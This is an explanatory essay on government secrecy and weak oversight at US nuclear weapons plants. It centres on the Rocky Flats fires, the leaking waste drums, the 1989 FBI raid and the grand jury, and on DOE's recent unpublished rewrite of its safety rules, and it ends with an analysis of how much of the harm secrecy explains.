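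The committee accepted that environmental laws apply to secret programmes but had doubts about enforcement. These laws protect people mainly through public review, in which an agency publishes its plans and people who might be harmed can object. If the agency classifies its environmental assessment or invokes a national security exception, almost nobody outside can object, and the committee found that the government had not put adequate substitutes in place. The committee wanted some form of independent scrutiny in place of public review, records good enough to satisfy the people affected, and disclosure as soon as possible afterwards.

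The Safety Board only partly meets this need. It can examine the nuclear safety of a secret plant, but it can't forbid a release. It also doesn't cover every agency that might want to carry one out, such as the Air Force, which wanted the Green Run in 1949.

### Oversight in 2025 and 2026

The Board needs three members for a quorum, and it lost its quorum early in 2025. Its acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left in October 2025 at the end of his second term. Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, was then the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). Exchange Monitor reported that President Trump had not by then nominated anyone to the Board since returning to office. DNFSB's *Press Releases* still listed no new member in April 2026.

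The Board had also lost its quorum in October 2023, before Trump returned to office. Congress had contributed to the shortage with a law for fiscal year 2020 that, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired.

After a year without a quorum, the Board can no longer issue formal recommendations and can offer only "nonbinding advice", The Spokesman-Review reported, citing the GAO's findings. Formal recommendations were never binding either, but they require the Secretary to reply in public, and informal advice does not. The staff can still inspect plants and write reports, though DOE can more easily leave those reports unanswered.

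DOE has meanwhile relaxed its rules for experimental commercial reactors. In May 2025 Trump ordered the department to approve at least three of them, aiming to have them running by 4 July 2026. DOE oversees these reactors under the authority it has long used for its own, although they are not weapons plants. In *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, Brumfiel (2026) reported for the US public radio network NPR that officials had rewritten more than a dozen safety orders without publishing them, and had shared the new versions with the companies they were regulating.

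NPR obtained copies of the new orders and compared them with the old ones. The officials had cut about 750 pages, roughly two-thirds of the total. They removed the rule that operators must keep radiation doses as far below the legal limit as they reasonably can. They replaced a ban on radioactive discharges into public sewers, which had allowed a few exceptions, with a statement that such discharges "should be avoided". They also raised the worker dose that triggers an official accident investigation.

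Shorter rules can be just as safe. Kathryn Huff, who led DOE's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, thought the rule on keeping radiation doses low was worth reconsidering, because managers had often applied it too strictly. But she called the changes a clear loosening that the public should have been able to discuss, and asked why DOE could show the orders to companies but not to everyone else.

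DOE replied that it had shared early copies as part of an "iterative effort" to speed up its reviews "while maintaining safety and security standards". The copies NPR saw were not marked as drafts and had "Approved" on their covers. DOE published the orders the following month and said so in its response to NPR's Freedom of Information Act request, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026). Their publication confirms the rewrite but does not show that the new rules are unsafe.

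DOE did not need to classify anything to do this. Since the AEC's time, the agency running the complex has written many of its safety rules as internal orders, which it can change without notice. In January 2026, DOE also proposed dropping some respirator and welding standards for the same reactor programme, but those standards were federal regulations, so the law required it to publish the proposal.

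The department also created a new exclusion from environmental review for these reactors, as Brumfiel (2026) reported in February. It argued that their safety features, fuel and the amount of radioactive material inside them would limit the harm from any release. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long criticised the industry's safety record, strongly disagreed. Each company still has to ask for the exclusion.

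## Rocky Flats: fires, leaks and the 1989 FBI raid

Rocky Flats, 16 miles north-west of Denver, was the first nuclear weapons plant that the Justice Department investigated for crimes. From 1952 to 1989 its workers cast and machined plutonium into pits, the cores that set off hydrogen bombs. Dow Chemical ran the plant for the government until 1975, followed by Rockwell International until the end of 1989. When the AEC announced the project in March 1951, the Denver Post ran the headline "There's Good News Today". People nearby worried mainly that the plant would attract enemy bombers (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

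Plutonium is dangerous to inhale, and small chips of it can catch fire on their own. Workers handled it in glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets with gloves fixed into the walls. Fans drew air out of the boxes through filters. The Rocky Flats Toxicologic Review and Dose Reconstruction project's *Task 3&4 Final Draft Report* (1992) cites plant figures of 623 reportable fires between 1955 and 1974. Most were small, and the filters caught the smoke.

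### The 1957 fire

On the evening of 11 September 1957, two guards smelled burning rubber and found flames coming out of a glove box in Building 71. According to the Department of Energy's *The September 1957 Rocky Flats Fire*, some plutonium scrap had probably ignited by itself. Glass boxes were hard to seal without breaking, so the box was made of Plexiglas, which burns. A fire lieutenant wanted to use water, but a production supervisor and a radiation specialist feared it would start a chain reaction. Carbon dioxide had no effect. The firefighters sprayed water 27 minutes after the guards found the fire and put it out in about a minute, though it rekindled several times.

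By then the fire had spread to the filters. Staff had turned up the exhaust fans to protect people in the room from the fumes, and the draught fed the flames. The main filter bank held 620 filters, all flammable. Heat detectors there should have sounded an alarm and stopped the fans, but somebody had blocked the detectors to "eliminate operating difficulties". Gas exploded in the exhaust system, and a dark plume rose 80 to 100 feet above the stack. The filters burned until the next morning.

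The amount of plutonium that escaped is hard to estimate. Candelas Glows' *What the Studies Say* (2019), a set of slides by local campaigners, states that the fire destroyed the monitors in the smokestack, so later researchers had to rely on indirect evidence. *Plutonium releases from the 1957 fire at Rocky Flats*, a DOE-sponsored paper, used an approximate upper limit for the release to calculate a maximum off-site dose of 1.3 millirem. People receive about that much from natural sources in less than a week. The state's later study nevertheless counted the fire among the main ways the plant had exposed its neighbours.

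A few weeks after the fire, the plant's director of health physics called the contamination "negligible" for practical purposes. Albright and O'Neill's *The Lessons of Nuclear Secrecy at Rocky Flats* reports that nobody told the public or the state government about a major plutonium release. The federal government had not even confirmed that the plant handled plutonium.

### The 1969 fire

Officials who investigated the 1957 fire recommended removing flammable materials from glove boxes, installing filters that would not burn, and improving the sprinklers. When plutonium caught fire in Building 776 on 11 May 1969, the glove boxes there still had flammable Plexiglas windows. Their radiation shielding was also flammable, and the ground floor of about 100,000 square feet had no automatic sprinklers. The fire spread along the conveyors that linked several hundred glove boxes, and firefighters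 needed about four hours to bring it under control.

Albright and O'Neill argue that officials "simply ignored" the lessons of the 1957 fire because of secrecy and the pressure to produce. They are right about the Plexiglas and the sprinklers, but the AEC had sped up the replacement of flammable filters. When the 1969 fire broke out, the building's exhaust systems had four or more stages of filters, and only a small part of one system failed. The roof also held. AEC investigators concluded that essentially all the plutonium had stayed inside, and the state's study later confirmed that the release was relatively small.

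General Edward Giller, the AEC's director of military applications, told Congress in 1970 that if the fire had been "a little bigger", firefighters might not have contained it. Hundreds of square miles might then have needed cleaning up. The plant's emergency planner had told investigators that the plant needed no plans for damage outside the fence, because serious contamination there was impossible.

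The AEC announced the fire in a press release nine days later. But according to Albright and O'Neill, plant officials resisted telling the public that any plutonium had left the site.

### The leaking drums

The worst contamination near the plant came from a field of waste drums. Machining produced oil and solvents full of plutonium particles. The plant had no good way to dispose of these liquids, so in July 1958 it began storing them outdoors in steel drums at the 903 Area. One of the solvents, carbon tetrachloride, broke down into hydrochloric acid, which ate through the steel. Workers found the first leak in July 1959.

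Dow first tried a centrifuge, which worked poorly, and then a still, but the acid corroded that too. Its third process was not ready until late 1965. When workers began emptying the field in January 1967, it held about 5,240 drums, about 3,570 of which contained plutonium. Staff had been reporting "highly plutonium contaminated" rabbits nearby, according to the Colorado Department of Public Health and Environment's *Citizen Summary 903 Area* (1999).

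Removing the drums exposed contaminated soil to the wind, which made things worse for a time. Five windstorms between December 1968 and April 1969, one of which reached 125 miles an hour at Boulder, carried much of the plutonium east and south-east of the plant. Workers finished covering the ground with asphalt in November 1969.

The Colorado Department of Public Health and Environment's median estimate is that 52 grams of plutonium (3.7 curies) blew off the site, with a range of 25 to 200 grams. The range is wide partly because nobody knew how much had leaked. Dow put the leakage at 86 grams by comparing what went into the drums with what came out, although it had no adequate record of what each drum contained. Rockwell later put it at 150 grams. *Historical Public Exposures Studies on Rocky Flats* mentions an upper limit of 800 grams.

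The plant did not record the leak as an accident. The Rocky Flats Toxicologic Review and Dose Reconstruction project found about 1,767 entries in the plant's accident database, but the database left out "as found conditions", such as the leaking drums. The AEC's national list of accidents omitted them too. The project's researchers also searched classified files and found no large release that was still secret in 1992. This is good evidence that the plant had no other disaster on this scale, assuming that staff would have recorded one.

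### The scientists who tested the soil

After the 1969 fire, two independent scientists, Edward Martell and Stuart Poet, tested soil around the plant for plutonium. They found orders of magnitude more than the plant's measured releases could explain (Geesamen, 1972, *Plutonium and Public Health*). Most people in Denver learned what the plant made when the two scientists told the public about their results, according to *Public Awareness and Resistance to Rocky Flats (1970-1989)*, a critical history of the plant by Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship.

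The AEC's own laboratory also found plutonium in the soil, but the pattern suggested that it came from the drum field rather than the fire. Scientists looking for the effects of a well-known fire had found a leak that the plant had known about for ten years. In 1970 Dow wrote to the head of Colorado's health department that "a few of the drums" had been found leaking in 1964. The AEC later counted about 420 that had leaked, including about 50 that had emptied completely.

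Westword, a Denver weekly, reported that independent samples contained more than 200 times the plutonium normally found in Colorado soil. Such multiples depend on the background level used. Candelas Glows uses 0.0434 disintegrations per minute per gram, which Martell measured, while the state uses 0.08. A sample at 200 times the lower level is at about 110 times the higher one.

### How the criminal case began

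Investigators eventually built a legal case on the plant's waste. After *LEAF v. Hodel*, the 1984 ruling on Y-12, DOE continued to dispute how much of Rocky Flats' waste the hazardous waste law covered. In 1985 it applied to Colorado for a permit without mentioning the plant's mixed waste. In 1987 it left out "residues", contaminated scrap from which it said it might one day recover plutonium. By 1989 the plant had accumulated about 4,500 drums of residues, some more than 20 years old.

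Jon Lipsky, an FBI agent in Denver, became interested in the plant after someone leaked a DOE memo to the Denver Post. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *FBI agent who raided Rocky Flats Plant to speak*, the memo called some of the plant's waste operations "patently illegal". The FBI opened an investigation in May 1987.

The next month James Stone, an engineer whom Rockwell had laid off in 1986, brought the FBI 2,300 pages of documents. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Rockwell Int'l Corp. v. United States* (2007), Stone alleged that Rockwell had forbidden its employees to discuss "any controversies" in front of DOE staff, and that it burned waste every day in an incinerator that had failed its tests in 1981.

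Stone had also warned Rockwell in 1982 about "pondcrete", blocks of cement mixed with toxic sludge from the plant's waste ponds. He thought that faulty piping would produce a bad mixture and that the blocks would fall apart. Many did, but because a new foreman used less cement to speed up production. The blocks Rockwell made before then were hard. According to the government, Rockwell knew about the soft blocks by October 1986, but DOE only found out in May 1988, when several began to leak.

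It isn't clear how much the case depended on Stone. Government lawyers Clement, Keisler and colleagues (2006), in *Rockwell Int'l Corp. v. United States*, wrote that Lipsky used Stone's information to obtain the search warrant. But Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992) concluded that the FBI had relied mainly on the permit application and other papers in the Colorado health department's files. If the jurors were right, the state already held much of the evidence. They wrote that the department had known of violations since November 1985 and had neither publicised them nor sought criminal charges.

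### The night flights and the raid

Lipsky later said that the investigation stalled under President Reagan and got the go-ahead after George H. W. Bush won the November 1988 election. That December, the FBI flew over the plant with infrared cameras on three nights. The cameras picked up heat from the incinerator in Building 771, formerly Building 71. DOE had closed the building in October, after three of its inspectors walked in without protective clothing because somebody had accidentally covered a warning sign.

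Lipsky set out the case in a 116-page affidavit supporting the search warrant. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Aerial Photos Spotted Peril at A-Plant, Affidavit Shows*, he alleged that the plant had illegally burned hazardous waste and discharged pollutants into a creek, and that Rockwell and DOE officials had falsely certified in 1985 that their groundwater monitoring complied with the law. He also questioned an $8.6 million bonus that DOE had given Rockwell in May 1987 for managing the plant well.

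On 6 June 1989 Lipsky went to the plant, supposedly to brief its staff on ecoterrorism (Young, 2026, *Fifty for 150*). About 75 FBI and Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) agents followed him in to seize records and take samples. Colorado's governor, Roy Romer, learned of the raid that afternoon. He had toured the plant twice and thought it had corrected its past mistakes. A judge unsealed the affidavit three days later, after a newspaper objected to the secrecy.

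According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Weapons Plant Target of Federal Raid* (1989), the Justice Department said the search posed no danger to national security because the agents sought evidence about waste, not about how the plant made weapons. Yet the grand jury said that since 1985 DOE had refused nearly every request by the state and the EPA to inspect the plant, citing either "national security" or their lack of jurisdiction. The raid suggests that outsiders could have inspected the plant's waste much earlier without learning weapons secrets.

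### The grand jury and the plea

A federal grand jury hears prosecutors' evidence in secret and decides whether to bring charges. The 23 jurors in this case, who included a rancher and a hairdresser, met for one week a month for about two years, starting in August 1989, and heard 110 witnesses. In testimony described in the Los Angeles Times' *Showdown at Rocky Flats*, a worker said that when he reported soft pondcrete, his foreman told him to cap the blocks with concrete to fool inspectors. A DOE inspector testified that after he reported leaks, the plant's manager built a fence to keep him away from the blocks.

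By August 1991 the jurors wanted to indict five Rockwell managers, three DOE managers, Rockwell, and EG&G, which had replaced it. They did not know that prosecutors had been negotiating a plea bargain with Rockwell for nine months. In November the prosecutors told them that the deal included no charges against individuals, and that the Justice Department would not allow them to issue a report. Barry Hartman, who was in charge of the department's environmental cases, argued that the law allowed such reports only about organised crime.

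The jurors refused to approve the deal and wrote a report anyway, without the prosecutors' help. When the prosecutors asked them to endorse the government's account of the case, they refused by a vote of eight to seven.

In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes, five of them felonies, and agreed to pay $18.5 million. The charges included storing soft pondcrete, spilling chromic acid and spraying waste water over fields. The fine was by far the largest yet for hazardous waste offences and the first that a DOE contractor had to pay without the usual indemnity, but it was only about twice the bonus that Lipsky had questioned.

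### What the jurors reported

Special Grand Jury 89-2 accused DOE and Rockwell of controlling what regulators could learn. In 1985, two of DOE's approximately 55 employees at the plant worked on environmental and safety matters, both part-time. DOE did not check Rockwell's data independently. Rockwell often drafted letters to regulators and reporters for DOE to retype on its own letterhead. DOE's new plant manager signed a long permit application during his first week without reading it.

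The jurors also criticised the EPA and the state for weak enforcement. An EPA supervisor testified that the agency would never have let a private company break the waste law so badly for so long.

The prosecutors told the jurors that no evidence supported some of their statements. At least one looks wrong, because the jurors wrote that DOE had left environmental compliance out of the criteria for Rockwell's bonuses, but the U.S. Supreme Court later described a contract in which the bonuses depended partly on environmental performance. The prosecutors did agree with the jurors' main point. The lead prosecutor, Kenneth Fimberg, wrote in the government's sentencing memorandum that DOE's local office "identified with rather than regulated Rockwell".

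### Was the plea too lenient?

The U.S. attorney, Mike Norton, told a House subcommittee that his office had charged the most serious crimes it could readily prove. Fimberg gave a different reason for not charging individuals. He had expected to find rogue employees burying waste in secret, but found managers doing what DOE wanted. "How do you indict a culture?" he asked. The plant also had no lawful way to store or treat some of its waste, so it could not operate legally, and Congress kept funding it despite knowing this.

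Lipsky disagreed, telling the subcommittee that he had substantial evidence against the plant's three highest levels of managers, according to Calhoun's *Wake-up Call*. The subcommittee's chairman, Howard Wolpe, compared Fimberg's argument to the defence at Nuremberg, where officials had said they were following orders. Wolpe concluded that the prosecutors had "bargained away the truth". The jury's foreman, the rancher Wes McKinley, objected that small companies were taken to court for less.

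Fimberg had a fair point about waste practices that DOE had openly approved, since a trial jury might well have refused to convict a manager for them. His point is weaker for false statements. DOE and Rockwell had claimed that the Building 771 incinerator was exempt from the waste law because it recovered plutonium, but Fimberg's memorandum said it had recovered none since at least 1980. The subcommittee's lawyer, Edith Holleman, thought Fimberg could have prosecuted people for that claim. The Los Angeles Times reported that Fimberg himself saw some possible basis for such charges and said he would have "wrestled further" over charging individuals if Rockwell had not settled. So the evidence was probably not as weak as Norton suggested, though one juror told the paper that this "was not a particularly strong criminal case".

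### What nobody proved

The most dramatic allegation was that the plant had secretly burned plutonium waste at night while Building 771 was closed. Lipsky told Congress there was plenty of evidence for it. The Justice Department said the incinerator had not been operating illegally, but according to Calhoun, Rockwell had refused to settle without that statement. Rocky Flats Facts' *Suspicions Confirmed*, by a writer with inside knowledge of the plant, agrees with an expert who told the department that the heat in the infrared pictures had probably come from the building's heating system. That is plausible, since it was December. The government brought no charge over the alleged burning, so no criminal court examined the pictures.

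The prosecutors accepted that the plant had treated hazardous waste in that incinerator, and they considered its claim to an exemption weak. They brought no charge because DOE had "endorsed and directed" the practice. So there is good evidence that the plant burned waste without a permit, but not that it did so secretly during the shutdown.

The jurors did not investigate whether the plant had endangered anyone's health. They heard testimony that radioactive material had reached local drinking water, but a prosecutor told them they could not bring charges over it because the Supreme Court had held that the Clean Water Act did not cover such material.

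A civil jury did hear evidence of concealment. Stone had sued Rockwell for defrauding the government, and the government later joined the suit. In 1999 the jury found Rockwell liable for the 18 months starting in April 1987, which covered the soft pondcrete, and rejected the claims for other periods. The award was about $4.2 million. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that Stone could not share in it because he had left before the soft blocks appeared and had been wrong about their cause.

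### The sealed evidence

In September 1992 the judge overseeing the grand jury, Sherman Finesilver, sealed its report because he thought it did not meet the legal standard of evidence. Somebody gave it to Westword, which published excerpts within days. Finesilver called for an investigation of the leak, and in December the Justice Department told the jurors that they were under investigation. Finesilver released an edited version of the report in January 1993.

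The jurors could still be punished for describing the testimony. Their lawyer, Jonathan Turley, tried to get them immunity so that they could tell Congress what they had heard. He says in *Grand Illusions* (1997) that he was within 24 hours of succeeding in late 1993 when a leak to a magazine ended the attempt.

Grand jury secrecy protects people under suspicion, who have no lawyer in the room to challenge what witnesses say. A trial would have let them answer in public, but the plea meant there was no trial. An ordinary rule of criminal procedure therefore kept the testimony of 110 witnesses from the plant's neighbours, without anyone having to classify it.

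### The state's dose study

The raid also led to a nine-year study of how the plant had affected people nearby. DOE paid for it, Colorado's health department ran it, and a panel appointed by Governor Romer oversaw it. Under Hazel O'Leary, DOE declassified important records on the two big fires for the researchers. In December 1997 the panel held a workshop where the public could challenge the estimate for the 1957 fire (O'Neill, 1998).

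The second contractor, Radiological Assessments Corporation (RAC), found that people had been exposed to plutonium mainly by breathing it. The plutonium came from routine emissions, the 1957 fire and soil from the 903 Area. Among the chemicals, carbon tetrachloride posed the highest risk. Albright and O'Neill summarise the result as "few health risks" to the general public from plutonium. Albright had chaired the panel's subcommittee on releases, so he was not a wholly independent judge. Even so, both men severely criticised the plant because they thought the risk it had taken with Denver was unacceptable, however little plutonium had escaped.

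The main objection is that the estimates depend on poor data. The Los Angeles Times' *No Imminent Threat Found at Rocky Flats* reported in 1989 that DOE's own experts had found the plant's air samplers outdated, unreliable and badly placed. *Evaluation of Historical Environmental Data*, one of the study's reports, says that measurements of carbon tetrachloride and beryllium outside the plant were very limited. Critics had long suspected that the fires released more plutonium than DOE admitted. The study also did not cover the plant's workers.

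These are reasons to doubt the exact figures, but researchers could check them better than the Hanford figures. Hanford's iodine decayed within months, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so researchers can still measure what fell on the ground. They cannot tell from soil how much people inhaled from the 1957 smoke, which remains the least certain part of the estimate.

### The neighbours' suit and the site today

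In 1990 property owners near the plant sued Dow and Rockwell. They claimed damage to their land and its value, so they did not have to prove that plutonium had made anyone ill. A jury found for them in 2006, and with interest the judgment came to $926 million. An appeals court overturned the judgment in 2010, but in 2015 the same court let the owners pursue their claim under state law. The companies settled the next year for $375 million, which the government paid. The settlement is consistent with the dose study, since buyers may pay less for a house near a plutonium plant even if the risk is small.

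DOE's contractors finished cleaning up the site in 2005. The former industrial area is still closed to the public, but most of the land around it became a wildlife refuge, which opened to hikers in 2018. Lipsky had called that plan dangerous when he retired from the FBI. But local governments were "highly confident" in the cleanup, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Weapons Site Still Unsafe, Says Ex-FBI Agent*, and a spokesman said nobody had refused them any information.

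The argument has continued since the refuge opened. In 2019 a soil sample from the route of a proposed toll road beside it contained 264 picocuries of plutonium per gram, more than five times the cleanup standard of 50. A second test on the same sample gave a far lower result, which suggests the first had picked up a single hot particle. Officials could reasonably say average levels were low, but opponents could reply that a person might inhale such a particle. In 2024 opponents sued to stop a new trail connection into the refuge, but a judge let the work continue.

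## How much of the harm secrecy explains

Secrecy explains a harm only if openness would have prevented it or ended it sooner. One way to start is to measure how long insiders knew of a danger before the public did, since few outsiders could act in the meantime. The table below dates insiders' knowledge from the first year scientists or officials clearly had evidence of the danger. It dates the public's knowledge from the year a substantial account reached a wide audience, even if an obscure report had appeared earlier.

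| Case | Harm or danger began | Insiders knew | Public learned | Through whom | How officials withheld it | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, routine iodine | 1944 | 1946 | 1986 | A reporter and citizens' groups | Classified | 40 |
| Hanford, Green Run | 1949 | 1949 | 1986 | A reporter and citizens' groups | Classified | 37 |
| Plutonium injections | 1945 | 1945 | 1986 | A House subcommittee, later a reporter | Classified | 41 |
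| Oak Ridge mercury | 1954 | 1970 | 1983 | A local newspaper | Classified | 13 |
| Utah sheep deaths | 1953 | 1953 | 1979 | Congressional hearings | Partly classified, partly kept from a court | 26 |
| Nevada iodine, national doses | 1951 | 1966 | 1997 | National Cancer Institute, on Congress's orders | Not classified; no agency compiled the figures until Congress required it | 31 |
| Uranium miners | 1948 | 1950 | 1960 | Public Health Service scientists and the press | Informally | 10 |
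| Savannah River reactor incidents | 1960 | 1960 | 1988 | Congressional committees | Informally; reports stayed with the plant and regional office | 28 |
| Rocky Flats waste drums | 1959 | 1959 | 1970 | Two independent scientists | Informally | 11 |

The median delay is 28 years. In none of the nine cases did the AEC, its successors or their contractors volunteer the information.

The four fully classified cases took an average of 33 years to become public, and the four unclassified ones took 20. About half of this gap exists because the classified cases began earlier, and eight cases are too few to say much about the rest. The dates also involve some judgment. Oak Ridge's staff measured mercury in the creek from the 1950s but did not understand the danger of eating the fish until about 1970. Counting from 1954 would lengthen the delay in that case from 13 years to 29.

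Five of the nine disclosures came between 1983 and 1988, although the harms had begun at very different times. This suggests that the timing of disclosure depended heavily on when outsiders gained the means and the motive to ask. Quist's chapter *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* describes one relevant legal change. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges in Freedom of Information Act cases could not question a document's classification if the agency had followed its own procedures. Congress changed the law the next year to let judges examine the documents. About a decade later, requests under the Act led to the release of the Oak Ridge and Hanford records.

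### How secrecy can prolong a failure

In the 1990s Congress set up the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997), known as the Moynihan Commission after its chairman, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. It treated secrecy as a form of regulation. Governments publish ordinary regulations because they tell people how to behave, while secrecy controls what people may know. In *Chairman's Foreword*, Moynihan called secrecy "the ultimate mode" of regulation because citizens do not know that it applies to them. This helps to explain why secret mistakes last, since people cannot complain about a decision they have never heard of.

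Secrecy is most directly harmful when people could easily have protected themselves. In St George in 1953, families could have given their children powdered milk. If the iodine in fresh milk halves every eight days, children who avoided it for the first 24 days after a test would have escaped

1 − (1/2)^(24/8) = 7/8

of the dose. The AEC later estimated that infants there had received 120 rad, and a prompt warning might have reduced this to about 15. The real saving would have been smaller, because some families would have missed the warning or ignored it. At Hanford in 1945, openness would have helped less at first, because nobody there yet knew that the iodine travelled through milk. Workers can be in the same position as neighbours. Albright and O'Neill mention uranium workers at Paducah, Kentucky, who for much of the Cold War did not know they were being exposed to plutonium, and so had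 no reason to ask for protection from it.

Secrecy also keeps out scientists who might notice a mistake. Staff at Rocky Flats had known about the leaking drums for ten years when two outsiders found the plutonium by testing soil samples. At Hanford, no dairy scientist saw the readings from animals' thyroids. Quist gives an older example from the British navy, which chose a gun-control system in secret in 1912 and 1913. The secrecy contributed to its choice of the inferior system, and the navy suffered for it at the Battle of Jutland.

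In 1970 a Pentagon task force of scientists, chaired by Frederick Seitz, warned that classifying technical information could do more harm than good by "stifling critical discussion and review". It thought the government could classify up to 90 per cent less of this information, according to *A Culture of Secrecy*, a chapter of the Moynihan Commission's history. The task force was mainly concerned with scientific progress, but its argument also applies to safety.

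Regulators need access as well. DOE turned inspectors away from Rocky Flats, citing national security. It was also the only federal agency exempt from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces workplace safety rules. High Country News' *workers need protection* attributes this exemption to the autonomy and secrecy of DOE's nuclear work. But access was not always enough. Colorado's health department had evidence of violations at Rocky Flats for more than three years before the FBI raid and did little with it.

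In the sheep case, a judge ruled in 1956 without seeing the Hanford experiment on pregnant ewes. Even when plaintiffs know that a secret document exists, judges usually accept an agency's reasons for withholding it. Quist found that, as of 1986, no federal appeals court had upheld on the merits a ruling against an agency's claim that documents were classified. Still, missing evidence probably hurt the plaintiffs less than legal immunity did. People downwind of the Nevada tests convinced a trial judge that the government had been negligent, but they lost because it was immune.

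Managers can also use security to hide embarrassing facts, as the AEC did in 1947 when it kept human experiments secret for fear of lawsuits. Erwin Griswold argued the government's case against publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Nearly two decades later he wrote that the people who classify documents worry mainly about "governmental embarrassment of one sort or another". They also have an incentive to classify too much. Officials could get into trouble for classifying too little, but a House subcommittee in the 1950s looked for an official disciplined for classifying too much and found none.

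Vague rules make it easier for officials to let their own interests decide what stays secret. *An Inquiry into the Dynamics of Government Secrecy* (Aftergood, 2013) gives the example of the total US intelligence budget. The head of the CIA swore in a lawsuit that publishing the 1999 figure could damage national security. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission argued that a published budget would give intelligence chiefs more independence from the Pentagon, and the chiefs later became leading supporters of publication. Their interests had probably changed much more than the likely damage from publication.

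Finally, secret programmes can leave poor records. ACHRE found that officials often gave too little thought to keeping records that would later help exposed people learn their risks. It also found evidence that officials had considered keeping secret files for judging servicemen's radiation claims, and may have kept them. The government could not say clearly whether those files had existed. But much of the missing evidence was never recorded, even in secret. In St George, for example, nobody had properly measured the iodine in the milk.

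### Haste, ignorance and production

*Complex Cleanup*, a 1991 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, attributed the contamination largely to causes other than secrecy. It listed processes that inherently produce waste, the urgency of weapons production, ignorance and neglect of the consequences, and decades of self-regulation without "meaningful public scrutiny". Energy Secretary James Watkins had put more of the blame on secrecy in 1989, when he faulted "a 40-year culture cloaked in secrecy" and devoted to making weapons.

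The office also noted that many of the plants' problems resembled those at private factories that had released toxic waste. Private companies had no Restricted Data, yet they too contaminated soil and groundwater, so openness probably would not have prevented much of the ordinary chemical pollution at the weapons plants. The effect of secrecy on radioactive pollution is harder to judge, because few private factories produced similar waste.

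Wartime haste explains much of Hanford's iodine release, but less than its early timing suggests. The plant had released about 93 per cent of its total by the end of 1947, but Japan surrendered in August 1945, and the Army still wanted bombs after that. If Hanford released 45,000 curies a month throughout 1945, about 180,000 curies escaped between September and December, roughly a quarter of everything it released up to 1972.

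Ignorance is the best excuse for the early harm from both iodine in milk and radon in the mines. Secrecy can prolong ignorance, but it did not cause it in either case. Researchers everywhere had been free to work on the radon puzzle for decades. Ignorance was no longer an excuse for either hazard by the mid-1950s, well before the AEC stopped testing above ground in Nevada.

Pressure to meet production targets contributed to the harm throughout the Cold War. Savannah River ran reactors at power levels beyond what their emergency cooling could handle, and Rocky Flats used less cement in its waste blocks to make them faster. An open plant would have faced the same pressure, but it would have had to defend its choices to neighbours who gained nothing from extra plutonium.

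The evidence against self-regulation is stronger than the evidence against secrecy, because the uranium mines come close to a controlled comparison. The hazard was the same in AEC-owned and private mines, and little of the evidence about it was secret. Radon fell sharply in the AEC's own mines once it began closing sections that failed inspection, although secrecy had not changed. Elsewhere the two causes are hard to separate because secrecy helped preserve self-regulation, as when DOE argued against applying hazardous waste law to Oak Ridge.

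The AEC's dealings with film manufacturers provide a similar test of legal pressure. The agency had the same security reasons for withholding its fallout forecasts from Kodak and dairy farmers, but only Kodak threatened to sue. The AEC shared the forecasts when it faced a well-informed company that could calculate its losses. Indemnity and immunity removed much of this pressure in other cases, so they probably helped the secrecy last.

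### Progress in secret and harm in the open

Hanford's thousandfold cut in daily iodine emissions shows that an organisation can correct itself in secret, at least under favourable conditions. Its radiation protection staff were independent of production and could measure the iodine, and the remedy was simply to wait for the iodine to decay. Few of these conditions held at Savannah River or Rocky Flats. Hanford's improvement was also easy to reverse. Emissions peaked again in 1951, and secrecy prevented outsiders from questioning the increase.

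The harm to uranium miners is the hardest to blame on classification, because the danger was published. Publication did little for men who did not read medical journals and could not make the mines install fans. A direct warning in 1951 would have given them the chance to leave or demand ventilation, so informally withholding it probably led to some deaths. The number is impossible to know, because many of the men had few other jobs to go to.

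In the published human experiments, the problem was the medical profession's standards, since colleagues could read what the doctors had done and few objected. But publication gave later critics evidence of what had been done, which the plutonium patients' families lacked.

For decades no agency produced a national estimate of iodine doses, and the National Cancer Institute then held back the preliminary doses from its iodine study out of ordinary scientific caution. Removing classification would not have shortened either delay, though a deadline might have.

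Among the American cases, the more secret events generally did less measurable harm. ACHRE estimated that the Green Run would cause 0.04 deaths, and could not show that the plutonium had injured any of the 18 patients. The mines, by contrast, are associated with 335 extra deaths from lung cancer. Anyone in southern Utah could see the Nevada tests. The central estimate for iodine from those tests is 49,000 thyroid cancers, or about 2,500 to 4,900 deaths if 5 to 10 per cent are fatal.

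This pattern means that classification cannot explain most of the known deaths. It does not mean that secrecy made people safer, because fallout reached the whole country, whereas an injection reached one patient. Informal withholding, such as the silence about milk, may explain a larger share of the deaths than classification does. Both kinds of secrecy explain much more of what happened afterwards, when officials deceived surviving patients and kept evidence from the judge in the ranchers' case.

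### Mayak, asbestos and the Navy

The Soviet Union made its first plutonium at Mayak, beside a closed city in the southern Urals that appeared on no public map. From 1949 to 1956 the plant discharged nearly 3 million curies of waste into the Techa, a small river that supplied villages with drinking water. Researchers later found that villagers exposed to higher doses had higher rates of leukaemia and other cancers. In September 1957 a waste tank exploded after its cooling failed, spreading about 2 million curies beyond the site. The authorities moved more than 10,000 people away. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described the disaster in 1976, but the Soviet government did not acknowledge it until 1989. That 32-year delay is within the American range, so longer concealment does not explain why Mayak was so much worse. The plant's managers took far greater risks under Stalin's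 demand for a bomb, and the villagers had no independent courts or newspapers to help them. Mayak is good evidence that secrecy is dangerous when nothing else restrains officials, but it cannot show how much of the harm came from secrecy and how much from dictatorship.

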